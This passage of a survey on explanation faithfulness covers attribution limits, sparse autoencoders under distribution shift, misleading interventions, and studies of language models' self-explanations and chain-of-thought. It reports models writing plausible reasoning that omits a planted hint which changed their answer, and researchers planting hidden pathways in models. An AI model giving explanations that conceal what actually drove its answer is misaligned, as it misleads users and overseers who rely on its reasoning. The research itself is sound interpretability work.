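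Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to methods that satisfy completeness and a second property, linearity. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Suppose a user wants to decide from an attribution which of two behaviours a model shows near an input, such as rising or falling with income. Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed probabilities of a correct answer for models of each kind. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, and the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, then

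$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the attributions guarantees better results than guessing. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so switching to another such method may not help much.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so it does not show that attributions are uninformative for a particular model. For linear models, they are exact. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and under a condition on the baseline, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign in 25% to 50% of models.

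They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, so the result is weaker evidence about attributions for whole regions.

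The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient does not depend on a distant baseline, but the gradient is a guide only to the effects of sufficiently small changes. How small they must be depends on the model, and an attacker's alteration may cross several borders between a ReLU network's linear regions.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. This works well for one or a few features, but an attack that changes every feature slightly is harder to anticipate. In the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, changing any single pixel by 0.03 moves the score by only 0.0003, so testing pixels one by one would suggest that none of them matters. Adding up the absolute gradients shows how far the score could move if all the pixels changed together, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. A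 deep network's gradient varies with the input, so someone would have to search for the harmful combination of changes.

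## Explanations from a model's internal features under distribution shift

To find out how a model represents the pixels or words that an attribution map highlights, researchers often train a second network to describe the model's internal activations in terms of recognisable features. The second network also learns from data, so an input may be unfamiliar to both.

### Dictionaries of features

Write $h$ for the activations at one layer, a list of $d$ numbers. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then uses $z$ to rebuild the activations:

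$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training brings $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping the number of active features small. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of a feedforward block in the network and reconstructs the block's output.

People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which might all contain legal terms. They can then explain a prediction by listing the active features and switching some of them off to see how the output changes. These explanations are post-hoc because the model itself stays the same.

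A dictionary contains directions that helped reconstruct the model's activations on the dictionary's training text. That text is often much smaller than the model's own training data, so a dictionary may describe an input badly even when the model handles it well.

### The faithfulness gap

Lim, Kim and colleagues propose a geometric account of such failures in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They calculate the second-moment matrix of the activations, $M = \mathbb{E}[h h^\top]$, once for ordinary inputs ($M_{\text{ID}}$) and once for OOD inputs ($M_{\text{OOD}}$). Each eigenvalue of $M$ is the average squared size of the activations along the direction of its eigenvector. The $r$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span what they call the active subspace.

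Let $\Pi_{\text{ID}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ be the matrices that project onto the two active subspaces, and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ the one that projects onto the $r$ strongest directions in the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is

$$\Delta(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) = \|\Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are perpendicular.

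Their first bound limits how large the gap can become if the dictionary matched the active subspace for ordinary inputs:

$$\Delta(\Pi_{\text{ID}}) \leq \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{ID}}}\,\|M_{\text{OOD}} - M_{\text{ID}}\|_F$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{ID}}$ is the difference between the $r$-th eigenvalue of $M_{\text{ID}}$ and the next one. The second bound connects the gap to the projection loss, $L(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\|h - \Pi h\|^2$, which measures how much of the OOD activations lies outside a subspace. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of $M_{\text{OOD}}$ from largest to smallest, then

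$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta(\Pi_{\text{dec}})^2 \;\leq\; L(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{OOD}}) \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta(\Pi_{\text{dec}})^2$$

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and $r = 1$. On ordinary inputs the active direction is horizontal, and so is the dictionary's. On OOD inputs the active direction turns by 30 degrees, with eigenvalues of 4 along it and 1 across it. The projection matrices are

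$$\Pi_{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Pi_{\text{OOD}} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.43 \\ 0.43 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared gap is 0.5, the sum of the squares of the four differences. Projecting onto the new active direction loses 1, the eigenvalue of the perpendicular direction. Projecting onto the old direction loses $4\sin^2 30° + 1\cos^2 30° = 1.75$, so the extra loss is 0.75. Both sides of the second bound equal $\frac{4-1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The two sides are equal because there are only two eigenvalues, and in a real network they can differ greatly.

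The first bound is looser. If the eigenvalues for ordinary inputs are also 4 and 1, the two second-moment matrices differ by $3 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 2.12$. The bound then allows a gap of 1.41, twice the actual gap of 0.71.

A direction is "active" if the activations along it are large, but later layers may not use it and may instead base the prediction on a direction where the activations are small. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this for the small artificial network in their controlled experiment. They also describe projection loss as a surrogate for faithfulness and test faithfulness separately by switching features off.

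### Realigning the dictionary

Their correction uses about 2,000 activation vectors from the new kind of text, without labels. It begins by rotating the dictionary into the new active subspace:

$$\tilde{W} = U_{\text{OOD}}\, T\, U_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $U_{\text{dec}}$ and $U_{\text{OOD}}$ are the $r$ directions that span the old and new subspaces, and $T$ is the rotation or reflection that keeps $\tilde{W}$ closest to the original dictionary. In the two-dimensional example, a feature pointing along (1, 0) now points along (0.87, 0.5). The correction then refits the decoder to the $N$ sampled activations:

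$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|h_i - W z_i - b\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{geom}}\|(I - \Pi_{\text{OOD}})W\|_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\|W - \tilde{W}\|_F^2$$

The two penalties discourage features from leaving the new subspace and from moving far from their rotated positions. Both steps have exact solutions, so the correction needs no training. It took 0.5 seconds for the language model GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, not counting the search for good settings. Retraining the dictionary took about 39 minutes for GPT-2 Small and about four hours for Pythia-1.4B. The encoder does not change, so each input still activates the same features with the same strengths.

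Lim and colleagues tested three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages from after the models' training data ended (FineWeb), financial filings (Edgar), and prompts designed to induce false statements (HaluEval). They compared the correction with the original dictionary and five alternatives:

- giving unusual examples more weight in the original training
- fine-tuning the dictionary on the new text
- retraining it from scratch on the new text
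- adding a second explainer that learns the first one's errors
- retraining on text that the model itself had generated

Their main score resembles comprehensiveness. Let $\ell_0$ be the model's raw score for the target word when the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ replaces the real activations, $\ell_{\setminus 32}$ the score after switching off the 32 most important features, and $\ell_\varnothing$ the score with all features off. Then

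$$\text{nComp} = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{\setminus 32}}{|\ell_0 - \ell_\varnothing|}$$

Higher is better. The value exceeds 1 when the features that remain count against the target word. The results for transcoders were:

| Model and text | Gap of the original dictionary (maximum 11.31) | nComp: original | nComp: best alternative | nComp: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary | 5.89 | 1.011 | | 1.109 |
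| GPT-2, FineWeb | 6.17 | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2, Edgar | 9.79 | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2, HaluEval | 9.97 | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| Pythia, ordinary | 7.73 | 0.746 | | 0.820 |
| Pythia, FineWeb | 8.72 | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia, Edgar | 10.75 | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 |
| Pythia, HaluEval | 10.46 | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 |

The corrected transcoder has the highest score on all six unfamiliar sets. With sparse autoencoders, the correction scores highest in five of six cases, and retraining scores slightly higher for Pythia on FineWeb (1.681 against 1.677). On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correction raises the score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

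The table gives less support to the claim that the gap makes explanations unfaithful. In five of the six cases, the original dictionary scored higher on unfamiliar text than on ordinary text, even though its gap was larger there. Scores on different texts are hard to compare, as Chrysostomou and Aletras's results for random words showed, and the alternatives here don't include a random choice of features. The correction also helped on ordinary text, so part of its benefit may come from refitting the dictionary to a specific sample.

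Closing the gap can lower nComp. For GPT-2's transcoder on HaluEval, rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 (with a smaller $r$ than in the table), but nComp fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The encoder had learned to produce feature strengths for the old directions, which no longer matched after the rotation. Refitting without rotating first gave an nComp of 0.85, and the two steps together gave 0.96 with a gap of 1.59. Lim and colleagues also chose the settings for each kind of text partly by nComp, using separate prompts, which favours their method on that score.

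For sparse autoencoders, the gap was large before any shift. GPT-2's gap was 9.76 on ordinary text, 10.98 on Edgar and 10.95 on HaluEval. Two random subspaces of the same size in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a gap of about 10.8. A dictionary with 24,576 features can normally represent every direction in that space, so a large gap means that the dictionary and the activations are concentrated in different directions, not that the dictionary can't represent the activations.

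Realignment may also change what a feature means. People name a feature from the texts that activate it, which stay the same, but its effect on the output depends on its direction, which changes. For a prompt where the next word was "American", three features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55 in the original dictionary. After the correction, the same features with the same strengths favoured nationalities by 1.39. Lim and colleagues had picked these three by their effect under the corrected dictionary, which biases the example in the correction's favour. In a fairer test, they used only the original dictionary to choose nine features for nationalities, first names and professions. On new HaluEval prompts, each feature's effect kept its sign in 93% to 96% of cases. This is reassuring for those nine features, but most of the dictionary remains unchecked.

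### Dictionaries of random networks

Other experiments test whether a dictionary finds anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the randomisation test that some heat maps fail. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

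The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more clearly for small models. In a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, the scores were close to chance.

These scores do not prove that the dictionaries were unfaithful. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so a feature for that word may describe the network accurately, a possibility Heap and colleagues raise themselves. They also found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained networks but stayed tied to one or a few in the random networks, a difference the scores did not capture. A good description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects something learned.

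Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. This weakness is especially relevant to OOD explanations because rare features are the most likely to matter for an unusual input.

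On real activations from language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. In one restricted version, feature directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their starting positions. This is further than the turn in the two-dimensional example and enough to learn a good deal, so that version is less random than it sounds.

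Even two normally trained dictionaries can differ greatly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and found that, in one case, just 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary matched. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break down activations rather than as the list of features the model really uses. We cannot use the faithfulness gap to tell which dictionary is better, because it depends only on the subspace and not on the individual features within it.

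### Sparse features on new kinds of data

If sparse features capture general concepts, they should help to classify unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence is mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers using sparse features generalised better to OOD images than those using the original embeddings. In the image model DINOv2, 479 sparse features each matched a broad category, such as a group of related animals, almost perfectly, compared with 6 random directions and none of the model's own units.

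Results for language models were less encouraging. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. On the passages used for the search, the best features were about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on all the activations. On other data, some features worked well for equations with unknown variables but badly for yes/no questions. The probe was also inconsistent and did badly on questions about celebrities. The autoencoder's dictionary contained good features for several of these datasets, but the search on the original passages had not selected them.

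Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and gave this as one reason for reducing their work on the method. Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in a position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that the negative results concern concepts people already know how to look for, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding unexpected ones.

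Classification accuracy tests faithfulness only indirectly, because a feature may predict the label without affecting the model's output. A feature that predicts answerability for passages but not for equations may also describe the model accurately, if the model represents the two kinds of answerability separately.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A more direct test is to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) replaced part of a network with a simpler version and checked whether the network still gave the same answers.

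Friedman and his co-authors trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the matching opening bracket, which it does with an attention mechanism that compares vectors for different positions. They reduced these vectors to their strongest few dimensions, calculated from 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

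Another simplification made the model attend only to the position with the highest attention score. This version matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, where the original was correct about 75% of the time. The original made some of its errors because it spread its attention too widely, even though the correct bracket had the highest score. An explanation that mentioned only the highest-scoring bracket would miss the cause of those errors.

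The researchers found similar differences in models trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one attention component that helps to copy earlier words, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. They suggest that a dimension that varies little in ordinary data may be essential for unfamiliar inputs. This is also a reason to doubt that the directions with the largest activations, which the faithfulness gap depends on, are always the ones that matter. However, their experiments used small models and simplifications other than sparse autoencoders, so the results do not show how often sparse autoencoders fail in this way.

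### Interventions that create unfamiliar activations

Researchers usually check an internal explanation by changing the activations and observing the output, as Lim and colleagues did when they switched features off. Such changes can produce activations that no real input would, much as removing pixels produces unnatural images. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common techniques, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

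The change is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also produce the expected answer by the wrong route. Grant and his co-authors give an example with four activations and three ReLU units, whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. The third unit calculates $\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

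| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered examples become class A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The matching results could therefore mislead a researcher into thinking they have found the direction that separates the classes. In one experiment, Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence from natural activations by penalizing it, but they warn that smaller changes can still activate hidden pathways.

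Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that an earlier definition of such illusions would also rule out reasonable explanations. They attribute the reported cases to how the earlier researchers trained and evaluated their interventions.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models, whose tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions depended on them.

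A large distance from the nearest natural activations did not work as a warning sign that an intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, the AUC for detecting these interventions by distance was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

Liu and Chen did better by looking at later layers. They reran each intervention with later neurons held within the ranges seen in natural runs that gave the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This method detected the planted pathways well when individual neurons were outside their natural ranges (AUC 0.82 to 1.00). When only the combination of values was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version recovered some of the loss, but not on every model and task.

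In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes depended on unusual activity in later layers when Liu and Chen searched for a direction that controlled the choice between "is" and "are" and excluded the directions most likely to carry that information naturally. They treat these successes only as possible cases of a wrong mechanism, because an unmodified model has no planted pathway that they could switch off to check.

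## Language models' explanations of their own wrong or uncertain answers

People can also ask a language model to explain its own answer in words. This takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals. The model generates this self-explanation as text, in the same way as the answer, whereas an attribution is a calculation on the model, so anyone who knows the wolf model's weights can derive the 3 for snow. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the process of generating a self-explanation has no access to information about how the model made its prediction, so genuine introspection is unlikely.

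A language model can write an explanation supporting almost any answer. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered a maths question with option E. When they hinted that the answer was B, which was correct, the model produced a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint, so a reader could not tell from the derivation that the hint had changed the answer.

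Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, distinguish explanations written after the answer ("predict-then-explain") from those written before it ("explain-then-predict"). Only reasoning written before the answer, called chain of thought, can influence it, because the model generates the answer with that text as part of its input. Even then, the model might have given the same answer without the reasoning.

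### Biased prompts

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of written reasoning in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The cues included a pattern in the positions of the correct answers and an answer attributed to an authority. They systematically influenced the models' answers, but the cues did not appear in the written reasoning. When a cue leads a model to a wrong option, the reader therefore sees a plausible justification for a wrong answer.

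Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a version with four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to that option.
4. Count the reasoning as faithful if it mentions the hint.

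For each of three small Llama and Gemma models, at least 80% of the cases failed. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, some from early 2026. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final responses, so someone who reads only the response would usually see no mention of the hint. The rates also depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

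Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning may omit a hint because it is incomplete rather than unfaithful. They took reasoning that had failed the test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the text had affected the answer even though it left out the hint. They also sampled many explanations for each question. For one Gemma model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor in the hint was close to 90%.

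That last result is weaker than it sounds. If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$, but a user who reads only one has a 90% chance of not learning about the hint. An omission also matters more when the missing factor decided the answer, as with a hint that reversed the answer or the snow behind the "wolf" prediction.

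The test has become less useful for the most capable models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note that these models increasingly resist such cues, which leaves few switched answers to examine. They also report that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that resists a planted cue may still give unfaithful explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also rationalised answers to naturally worded questions with no planted bias, although reasoning models did better than others.

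### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues' alternative is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers on similar inputs. If a model explains that a patient probably has no heart disease because they are young, an observer might expect a different answer for an older patient.

They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In six of the datasets, the two cases differed in at most two features. A second language model, the predictor, saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

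$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors from 74.0% to 81.4%, closing about 28% ($7.4/26.0$) of the gap to perfect prediction. This share was positive for all 18 models tested, ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Results varied by subject, and on moral dilemmas the explanations from every Gemma model made predictions less accurate.

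Any sensible explanation might produce a positive gain, even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The difference was statistically significant in all five families, which is evidence that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model. But explanations from other models still provided 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations.

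For each of the ten models reported in detail, all five predictors saw the explanation and were still wrong in 6% to 15% of cases. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictors may have been wrong without them too. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved.

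Some failures occur because the model is inconsistent. If it answers the same question differently on different runs, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues attribute 5% to 15% of unfaithfulness in the Qwen 3 family to this. Based on their other figures, the share seems to be about a third for Qwen3-32B. Its gain was 35.6%, and even an observer who knew its most common answer to every question could reach a gain of only 77.8%, so inconsistency accounts for 22.2 of the 64.4 points separating it from a perfect score. The same calculation gives about a seventh for Gemma 3 27B. The 5% to 15% may be percentage points of predictor accuracy rather than a share of the failures.

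A faithful explanation of an inconsistent answer should mention the uncertainty. Mayne and colleagues write that they never saw a model do this, but their appendix quotes GPT-5.2 explaining that it had picked one of two equivalent outcomes "arbitrarily". Checking whether such a statement is true would require asking the model the same question repeatedly, which their test does not do.

They also asked each model to rate its confidence:

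| Stated confidence | Increase in predictor accuracy from the explanation | Share of the model's answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

Explanations tended to be more useful when confidence was higher, but answers were not more likely to be correct. This pattern was consistent for the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models but mixed for the smaller open models. Only about 2% of the predictions involved low confidence.

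### When a faithfulness score measures accuracy

Some tests of written reasoning partly measure whether the model is right. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined a score that Lanham and colleagues had proposed in 2023. It is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer without reasoning} = \text{answer with reasoning}\big]$$

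A high $U$ is supposed to show that the model did not need the reasoning, which was therefore probably a rationalisation. But a model may also give the same letter because it favours that letter. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing $U$ by $N$, the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter after someone shuffles the options. Three imaginary models answering four-option questions show what happens:

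| Model | $U$ | $N$ | $U/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, with or without reasoning | At least 90% | About 25% | About 3.6 or more |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always answers A | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The accurate model looks the least faithful whatever its reasoning contains, because two sets of mostly correct answers must mostly agree. In Bentham and colleagues' experiments, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% for the original score. They doubt that a measure so closely tied to accuracy is a valid test of faithfulness.

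*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) counts reasoning as unfaithful if the reasoning is correct and the answer is wrong, or the reverse. Under this definition, wrong reasoning that accompanies a wrong answer is not counted as unfaithful, even if the model reached the answer in some other way.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked GPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B whether two records described the same thing and which words had mattered to the answer. They accept that an explanation of a wrong prediction can be faithful, but their test still depends on the true labels, because it removes the highest-ranked words and rates an explanation as better the faster the model's F1 score falls.

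As with the formula in *F-Fidelity*, an explanation that correctly identifies the cause of an error can get a worse score, because removing the cause corrects the answer. A model that makes many errors also starts with a low F1, which can make its explanations look better. Teofili and colleagues found self-explanations less faithful than post-hoc methods that alter the records and query the model again. That comparison is safer than one between models, because both kinds of explanation are for the same predictions.

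Other tests do not use the correct answer. Siegel and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into a question and record whether the answer changes ($I = 1$) and whether the explanation mentions the word ($M = 1$). Their score is the correlation between $I$ and $M$. Copying the whole question into every explanation would not raise a model's score, because $M$ would always be 1. Across 62 models, larger ones scored higher. Larger models are usually more accurate too, but accuracy is not part of the score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same idea in training by rewarding explanations that mention an inserted factor only when it changed the answer.

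### Right and wrong answers compared

Evidence on whether explanations of right answers are more faithful than explanations of wrong ones is thin. Much of it comes from one collection of about 1,300 chains of thought by four models, which Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, introduced. Two experts read each one and judged whether it was faithful. The counts in the paper differ from those that Angdembay and colleagues obtained from the released data:

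| | Unfaithful, as Shen and colleagues report | Unfaithful in the released data |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 185 of 790 (23%) | 107 of 789 (14%) |
| Wrong answers | 204 of 393 (52%) | 233 of 514 (45%) |

In both versions, the experts judged reasoning unfaithful at least twice as often when the answer was wrong. They still judged about half of the reasoning behind wrong answers to be faithful. Shen and colleagues also report that unfaithfulness rose from 20% to 74% on out-of-distribution biology questions.

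However, the experts could see only the text, not the computation behind it. They looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps and contradictions, which can also lead to wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues think the experts probably knew which answers were correct. The difference may therefore partly reflect how convincing the reasoning looked.

Angdembay and colleagues used these labels to test automatic detectors of unfaithful reasoning. Predicting unfaithful reasoning only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.70. Of the detectors, only a language model prompted to judge the reasoning did better, at 0.78. Its AUC was 0.83 for right answers but 0.68 for wrong ones. None of the other detectors performed measurably better than chance on wrong answers, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

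One standard detector tended to score unfaithful reasoning as more faithful than faithful reasoning, with an AUC of 0.35. It removes each step of the reasoning in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, with larger changes supposed to indicate faithfulness. But a model that can solve a problem may recover the answer when a step is missing, while a model that depends on a rationalisation may not. The personal-attack classifier similarly kept its prediction when one of two insults was removed. The detector's result was similar when Angdembay and colleagues defined unfaithful cases as those where a hint changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it, a definition that required no expert judgement.

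Mayne and colleagues' test could also be used to compare explanations of right and wrong answers, because it scores an explanation against the model's later answers. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain of all 18 models although it answered only 52.6% of the questions with known answers correctly, so frequent errors do not prevent explanations from being informative on average. Sorting the pairs of cases by whether the first answer was right would show whether the explanations of wrong answers were informative.

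## What to show people when the model may be wrong

A heat map may show exactly which part of a dog's muzzle led a network to answer "Gordon setter", but someone who does not know what a Gordon setter looks like cannot use the map to check the answer. A faithful explanation helps a person catch an error only if that person can see something wrong with the reasoning it describes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore treats utility (whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals) as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Measuring utility takes experiments with people, and a good result does not prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with their example of helpful but unfaithful highlights.

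### Spotting a classifier's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to judge whether the image classifier ResNet-34 had labelled pictures correctly. About half of them saw pictures from ImageNet, and the rest saw dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the predicted label and the network's confidence, after a short definition of the label and three typical pictures of that class. One group for each dataset saw nothing more. The others also saw one of these:

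- a Grad-CAM heat map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that maximise the network's confidence in its answer
- a map from a salient-object detector, a separate program that outlines the most prominent object without using the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class whose internal features are closest to those of the picture

Nguyen and his co-authors had also tried the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. A gradient map can be this noisy even when it is an exact derivative.

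Half of the unaltered test pictures were ones that the network had misclassified. The table gives the share of pictures that people judged correctly:

| What people saw | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong | Dogs, network right | Dogs, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
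| Salient object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Nearest examples | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

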